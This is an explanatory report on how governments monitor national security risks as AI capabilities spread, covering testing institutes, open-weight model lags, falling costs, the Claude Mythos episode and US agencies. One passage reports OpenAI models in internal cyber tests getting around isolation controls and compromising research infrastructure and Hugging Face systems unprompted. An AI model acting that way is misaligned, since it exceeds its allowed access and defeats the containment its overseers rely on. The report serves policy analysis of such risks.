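# How governments monitor national security risks as AI spreads through society

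## What does it mean for a government to monitor AI risks as AI spreads?

A government monitors AI risks when it regularly gathers information in a common format about what AI systems can do, where people use them and what harm results. The national security part of this work covers threats to the country as a whole, such as an attack on its power grid. Other officials handle matters like unfair hiring software.

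AI risks are hard to monitor largely because of diffusion, the spread of an AI capability from its first developer to many users, products, sectors and countries. New capabilities tend to appear first in frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time and are built by only a few companies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes the underlying method (a language model) from the product a firm builds on it (an AI code editor) and from its adoption by individuals, who start making simple apps with AI. A government that looks only at the model sees only the first stage. By February 2026 the later stages were well under way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million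 or more. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

### Capabilities, use and harm

Officials can monitor what AI models can do, how people use them and what harm results, using different methods for each. To learn what models can do, they run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can, for example, find software flaws or give expert help in biology. Government testers can run some of these evaluations before a model is released if the developer gives them access. To learn where and how people use AI, officials need surveys of businesses or data from the companies that host models. To learn about harm, they rely on reports of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Incident reporting schemes require or invite people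 to tell an authority about these events within a set time.

A test score alone is a poor guide to danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a 2026 workshop and focuses mainly on cyber risk, biological security and large-scale manipulation, treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. Danger arises when someone who wants to do damage has a capable model and a vulnerable target. A higher score on a hacking benchmark therefore need not mean more successful attacks, and the danger can grow while the score stays the same because more people have the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to infer the level of risk from a result.

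In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed that governments monitor AI models after release by linking data on which industries build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. They cited medicine as a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration connects data on a drug's effects across the population with individual doctors' observations, and can then change the drug's warning label or withdraw it.

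Data on AI use is patchy, and private companies hold much of it. Anthropic mapped conversations with its own chatbot by region in the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) uses Microsoft's telemetry, the signals that software sends back to its maker. It estimates that a global average of 15% of working-age people use AI, with 59% in both Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The telemetry is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, where a Western security service would probably most want figures.

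A government that monitors AI watches the technology. It might test how accurately facial recognition systems identify people and keep track of who sells them. This differs from using AI to watch the population, such as by following people through a city with facial recognition. The distinction is less clear when officials want usage logs, because people type private matters into chatbots. Stein and colleagues propose that officials rely on logs that users consent to donate, or on methods of analysis that protect privacy.

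### The main dangers

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The risks that matter most for national security include all three kinds.

Security analyses by AI companies indicate that malicious actors and state-linked groups use AI tools in their cyber operations, though each company sees mainly its own customers. Governments have begun to act on the cyber capability itself. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic in 2026 to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities.

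Concern about biological and chemical weapons rests more on what testers cannot rule out. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Conventional terrorism raises a similar concern. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, obtained detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Neither finding shows how much such help improves an attacker's chances of success.

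Influence operations are covert attempts, often by a foreign state, to steer opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) gives the example of an authoritarian government using a model to produce propaganda tailored to each reader. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-generated content can be as effective in experiments as content written by people.

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a country, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and telecommunications. These systems can fail even when nobody attacks them. For example, if many payment firms depend on one hosted model, a fault at the host could stop them all at once. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments collect data from hosts on how many minutes per month a model is unavailable. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors the uptime of payment providers such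 as Visa.

The last danger is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, act outside their instructions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that this happened during the company's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

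*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists three of these dangers as already evident in practice: criminal misuse, damage to the integrity of information and risks to critical systems. For the rest, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Why arms control is a poor model

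States own every nuclear weapon. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, so inspectors can keep track of them. Seismometers on other continents can detect an underground test. For most other military technology, the state is at least the buyer and can read the specifications.

Private companies build AI, and they decide what to tell the government unless a law compels them to disclose it. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its hardware and the amount of computing power behind it, citing competition and safety. AI also has many uses, and OpenAI points out that the abilities that help defenders find and fix software weaknesses also help attackers exploit them. A burst of requests to search a hospital's network for flaws might look much the same whether it came from an intruder or from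 the hospital's own security staff.

AI models are also easy to copy. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it out of its developer's sight. Stein and colleagues observe that if a cloud company hosts the copy, somebody still processes the usage data. But if thousands of people run copies on their own machines, there is no central place to collect that data.

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because training a frontier model takes large clusters of chips in buildings that satellites can photograph. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists procurement announcements and energy flows as other signals that outsiders can observe. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged computing power much easier to monitor than data or talent, but warned that more efficient methods could make it a worse guide to capability. Satellite images of a data centre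 also cannot show what people later do with copies of the finished model.

### The proposals of 2021 and 2023

Before chatbots were widely used, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should track AI as they track inflation or road traffic. Companies were deploying systems faster than governments could follow, they wrote, and when something new appeared, such as Clearview AI's facial recognition or deepfake video, officials convened experts ad hoc, which was too slow. These technologies had been in research and development for well over a decade, and researchers routinely published papers and benchmark scores, so a government that had followed those publications could have prepared.

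Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement over time. They used facial recognition as an example. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial computer vision systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark thought such periodic audits were insufficient because firms keep updating their products, and they wanted a continuous stream of results.

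They proposed that governments measure both deployed systems and progress towards new capabilities, tracking which research fields attract attention, how quickly benchmark scores improve, and how much data and computing power go into the leading results. For security, they suggested following public research and code on tracking pedestrians across cameras, recognising speakers by voice, and software that attacks or defends other software by itself. A spike in publications on AI for cyberoffence might prompt a government to spend more on cyberdefence.

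Whittlestone and Clark expected government monitoring to do much more than give early warning. Officials could check whether a system still complied with regulation after an update. They could also publish rankings that reward better products, compare their country's AI sector with others and direct research funding accordingly. Without monitoring, Whittlestone and Clark predicted, harmful deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried laws, and private firms would fund measurement schemes that suited their own interests.

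Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' internal information. Officials would mostly study what any customer could buy, with some confidential exchange about security threats. Two years later, when leading laboratories were publishing less, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* went much further. It asked laboratories to send the British government voluntary "training run reports" covering the computing power behind a new model and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The reports would ideally arrive at least a month before training and a month before release. The proposed team consisted of a policy manager and two subject experts. Mulani and Whittlestone also warned that laboratories that share bad results might stop running the tests that reveal them.

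The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked in July 2023 which gaps in AI monitoring government was best placed to fill. Groups outside government were already monitoring AI. Stanford University, for example, published the annual AI Index, and the research group Epoch kept a database of over 500 models. The Institute found these efforts useful but said they depended on what companies chose to publish, and that some relied on volunteers or on small organisations that might not last. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database was also more likely to capture spectacular public failures than small, pervasive ones.

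A government can do things that these groups cannot. It can require developers to report computing power and the origin of training data in a standard form. It can receive commercial secrets as a trusted intermediary, by agreement or under statute, and it can work with other governments on global comparisons. This cooperation mattered to Britain because companies were developing many frontier capabilities abroad.

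The Ada Lovelace Institute thought ministers should leave some data collection to regulators. Medical regulators, for instance, understand how hospitals use diagnostic tools and can put the figures in context. But one general-purpose model may be used in hundreds of applications across different sectors, and it would be wasteful for every regulator to examine it separately. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* describes the same problem in Britain, where each regulator is expected to maintain its own expertise and keep pace with more capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a central body to deal with model developers directly. The first pilots the institute proposed were a national repository of AI harms, regular figures on computing power, and advance notice of large training runs.

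Parts of both programmes now exist. Governments have testing institutes, such as the US Commerce Department's CAISSI (known as CAISI until autumn 2026) and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) also lists serious-incident reporting duties, updated risk registers and response plans. The United States also has a framework for reviewing models, but it had not published the text by mid-October 2026, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

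### From signal to response

Information about AI risks protects people only if someone acts on it, so monitoring involves four steps, which are signal, assessment, decision and response. A signal is any evidence that a danger may have changed: a test result, an incident report, or threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking or preparing to attack and what tools and methods they use. Assessment establishes whether the signal is real and how serious it is. Someone with authority then decides what to do. The response might be to limit access to a model or warn hospitals. The domestic measures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) match these steps closely. They include confidential information-sharing by AI laboratories, a government team to assess models, a strategy body under White House leadership, and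 the capacity to respond to incidents.

In practice, a government may have to secure a provisional response to a risk before it can finish assessing it. Hiscott and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI first restricted its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released it to the public on July 9.

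Monitoring can also fail to lead to action. Whittlestone and Clark feared that a measurement body might never quite connect with the people who make policy. Monitoring may also detect a danger that official planning leaves out. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The same paper describes "if-then commitments", which some developers have adopted voluntarily, as one way to shorten the path from warning to response. If a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous capability, a measure fixed beforehand takes effect, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. These commitments still need a test that can show when a model has crossed the threshold, and *The Closing Window* stresses that the weakness of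 current benchmarks makes clear red lines hard to draw.

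## How long does a new capability take to spread?

A warning about a dangerous AI capability helps only if there is still time to act on it. The policy researcher Helen Toner called this time the adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It starts when the capability first appears at the frontier, or somewhat earlier if officials can forecast it with confidence, and ends when the capability is widely available. During this time, a country knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

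Officials know where to look for frontier models, because so few companies can build them. But once somebody has reached a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner writes that a task which needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

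She therefore rejects permanent restriction as a defence against terrorists, though she accepts short delays. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also stresses the burdens of restriction. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

A government can lengthen the buffer by making it start sooner or end later. Better forecasts make it start sooner. For example, some AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. Delays between a private frontier model and its open equivalent make the buffer end later. Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive software with the best models available, and stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.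 She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch. She also warns that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without a new release for officials to notice.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost of training with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, which we can write as H(*i*). The quality of the algorithms, A, determines how good a model those operations produce. Performance *p* is therefore:

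*p* = A(H(*i*))

Training an AI model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of roughly 3.8-fold a year.

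When developers can get more performance for the same money, smaller ones can afford a level that only the richest could afford before, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The richest developers also get better performance from their larger budgets, which is the performance effect. So a capability can spread to many new developers while the companies that introduced it stay ahead. Their lead grows if they raise their spending faster than everyone else, as they have in the past, or if they keep their best algorithms secret. It shrinks when performance on a task has an upper limit. For example, software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and latecomers catch up.

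If this is right, dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at a few companies with very large computing budgets. Pilz and colleagues want governments to oversee those companies and learn from them early, because society has to prepare its defences before others catch up. The leading models can help with this, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. This may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage over defenders.

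METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how quickly the most capable models improve. It estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, task length grows by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6)), so a model exactly six months behind would manage eight or nine hours. If both kept improving at this rate, the lag would remain six months but the gap in hours would grow.

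### How far behind open-weight models are

In this model of training costs, a latecomer still has to pay for training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids that cost, so the release of a capable enough one is a practical sign that a buffer has ended. Criminals can misuse a closed model before then, but its developer can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights.

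Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and looking up when a closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, applies this method to cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) reports that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points may mean little.

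In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found a much shorter lag in overall ability. He used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

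The two lags differ partly because the tests cover different skills. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, for example, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's overall measure when its weights came out, but it was weak at hacking by frontier standards. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Epoch AI also found a shorter lag on its general index, an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

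Developers may also hold back a model's hacking ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code or inputs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

Timing explains another part of the difference. Epoch AI made its cyber estimate in October, and Moonshot did not publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until November 4. The lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open release. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days when the weights came out and 93 days a month later. He counts from the closed model's public release, which leaves out any time the laboratory had it privately, so a government with pre-release access could have more warning than his figure suggests.

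The measured lag also depends on whether the test data is public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

UK AISI uses its own hacking tests to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also placed it in simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as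 far in that attack as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

### How fast the price falls

An attacker who has downloaded a model still has to pay to run it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Their figures are for using a model, whereas Pilz, Heim and Brown wrote about the cost of training one.

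We can use such a rate to estimate when a capability will become affordable. If the price falls by a factor *r* each year, a fall by a factor *k* takes ln(*k*)/ln(*r*) years. Suppose one kind of attack costs $10,000 in computing today, and small criminal groups would start to use it at $100. The price would have to fall 100-fold, which at 13-fold a year takes ln(100)/ln(13) = 4.61/2.56, or about 1.8 years.

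The average conceals a fast start. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. The formula gives very different waiting times for these rates:

| Annual fall in price | Time for a 10-fold fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
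|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (new level of performance) | 6.4 months | 12.8 months |
| 13-fold (average) | 10.8 months | 21.5 months |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 17.9 months | 35.7 months |

Each row assumes a constant rate, but the actual rate changes. Still, an official worried about a brand-new capability should plan with something closer to the top row.

The cost of reaching a given score on a single test can fall faster than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall that would have taken about 31 months at the average rate.

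None of the five benchmarks tests hacking, but UK AISI used its own hacking tasks to compare the prices of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later and had similar ability on the short tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

### Claude Mythos, April to December 2026

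On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) gives the number of organisations with access as about 150. In effect, Anthropic was trying to create an adaptation buffer while also using it.

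Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Anyone who had planned around that trend had that much less time to prepare. The advance was clear in writing exploits, which most of the benchmarks test.

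It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but the funding that came with Glasswing may explain much of that rise. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This uncertainty matters a good deal to officials trying to forecast the next jump, but little to defenders, who can repair the flaws whichever model found them.

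The restricted period lasted only nine weeks from April 7. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, again with restricted access, and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The public version came with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The US government's export-control directive of June 2026 then restricted access to both models. Anthropic's August update, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, describes its efforts to widen access for defensive work.

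Some observers thought that open-weight models had already made these restrictions pointless. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It also covered a warning from leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI was months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

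That was premature for the abilities that had caused the alarm. In UK AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, which came well before Mythos Preview. In October, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Kimi K3.1 Pro then closed much of the gap. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level, although neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights just under five months after the release of Mythos 5 and seven months after the first restricted access to Mythos Preview, a slightly weaker model. The comparison covers attacks on whole networks, and Kimi may still be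 further behind at writing exploits because Moonshot reduced that ability.

A 30-day government review lasts a sixth as long as a six-month lag and about a third as long as a three-month one. If testers finish before the model's release, the 30 days come on top of the lag, because researchers usually count the lag from release. However, developers in other countries can keep working during the review. A government gains from the review only if the findings reach software makers and infrastructure operators soon enough for them to start repairs.

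### Attackers and institutions move at different speeds

All these measurements give the time until somebody can obtain a capability, but many people and organisations take much longer to use it. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions are slow to adopt available AI capabilities because people have to change how they work and organisations have to change their rules. If so, a new model should affect society years after its benchmark scores come out, and governments have more time than a six-month lag suggests.

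A test of AI models on ordinary office work gives some support for this. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model could reliably meet the organisation's standards, and that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. An employer whose standards the models can't reliably meet has good reason to wait before adopting them.

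Slow adoption delays defenders more than attackers. A hospital that wants new security software has to find the money, choose a supplier, check that the product works with old medical equipment and keep the wards running during installation. An electricity company has similar constraints. A criminal who downloads a model needs nobody's approval and can tolerate many failed attempts.

Attackers have difficulties too, since they need suitable targets and a way to profit from a break-in, and a state hacking unit may have its own bureaucracy. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5, which scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview, came out in April 2026 without causing a catastrophe. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that October, which people called "Black October" and which strained the specialists who respond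 to cyberattacks. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were fixing flaws.

A security fix can help attackers by revealing the flaw it repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with this ability only has to strike before the target installs the update, and many hospitals and utilities install updates late because they cannot easily interrupt their services.

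One way Toner's strategy could fail, she writes, is that security at critical infrastructure providers is hard to overhaul. Suppose that a utility needs twelve months to replace vulnerable control software and that open-weight models are six months behind the frontier. If the utility waits until a frontier model can exploit the software, it will finish six months after open-weight models can do the same. To finish in time, it has to start six months before any frontier model has the capability, which means relying on a forecast.

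## Which bodies do the monitoring, and what are their powers and resources?

Utilities that must start repairing their software before AI models can exploit it rely on others to forecast what models will be able to do. In the United States and Britain, much of the public evidence for these forecasts comes from two small government bodies, one in each country, that test models. Neither body can compel a company to answer questions, and both see unreleased models only if developers agree. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand documents from a developer and fine it for refusing.

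### CAISSI and its predecessors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. A few days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

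The institute survived and continued to rely on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The institute still published some results, including those from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it ran jointly with its British counterpart in late 2024.

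In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this in ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the same core mission under a new name. But the emphasis changed. The focus areas NIST (2026) presented in March included secure deployment and competition with China, as well as supporting AI adoption throughout the US economy and shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, so the office that looks for dangers in American models was also supposed to promote their use.

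CAISI then lost two leaders in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the move partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a September 29 executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after that order.

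The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let publication resume (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on the findings, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

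The halt was only partial at first. NIST released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, and a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, came out later that month. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had required the centre to study this and to publish "as appropriate". By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

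### How little money CAISSI has

CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and finds that the British institute has almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

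The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers $15 million too little for CAISI to do the work the AI Action Plan gives it, including continuous monitoring of the whole AI landscape. The administration seems to agree. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, told FedScoop that it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

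Obernolte's figure will be hard to reach soon. According to Transformer, members of the House science committee tried to put more money into the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's existing duties into law. House rules barred them from exceeding the appropriations committee's ceiling, so the bill stopped at $20 million.

More funding alone would not give CAISI more influence. It already has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. When the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do. Yet Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the outcome. The decision came out of a contest between people with access to the president,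 including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks.

### Reporting to the White House

In autumn 2026 the administration asked CAISSI's officials to also report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

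Critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress findings, even those about biological weapons, to suit the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps funding, from being closer to the president.

Both views have some merit. The White House removed a director and restricted publication while CAISI answered only to the Commerce Department, so the old arrangement gave it little protection. CAISI's tests also carried little weight in June, when White House officials were deciding, and reporting to them directly might have helped. But that influence wouldn't help outsiders, who can't check whether officials have softened a finding if they never see it. Whether CAISI publishes again will be a better sign of its independence than whom it reports to.

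### The NSA, the Treasury and CISA

In June 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up the government's review of frontier models and gave the leading role to other agencies. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify.

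*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the order as a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. The turn is still cautious, because developers submit models voluntarily and the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

The order does not name CAISI. NIST's director takes part for the Commerce Department, but only to advise the leading agencies. Roughly, the NSA runs the classified cyber tests, while NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Because the order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping people make a pathogen would not count as covered.

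The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate their work to find and fix software flaws. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. The order gives it no such power over private hospitals or electricity companies, to which it can offer only tools and advice.

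None of these agencies received new money for the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in 2027. CISA was poorly placed to take on more work. *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency was rebuilding after workforce cuts and had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director.

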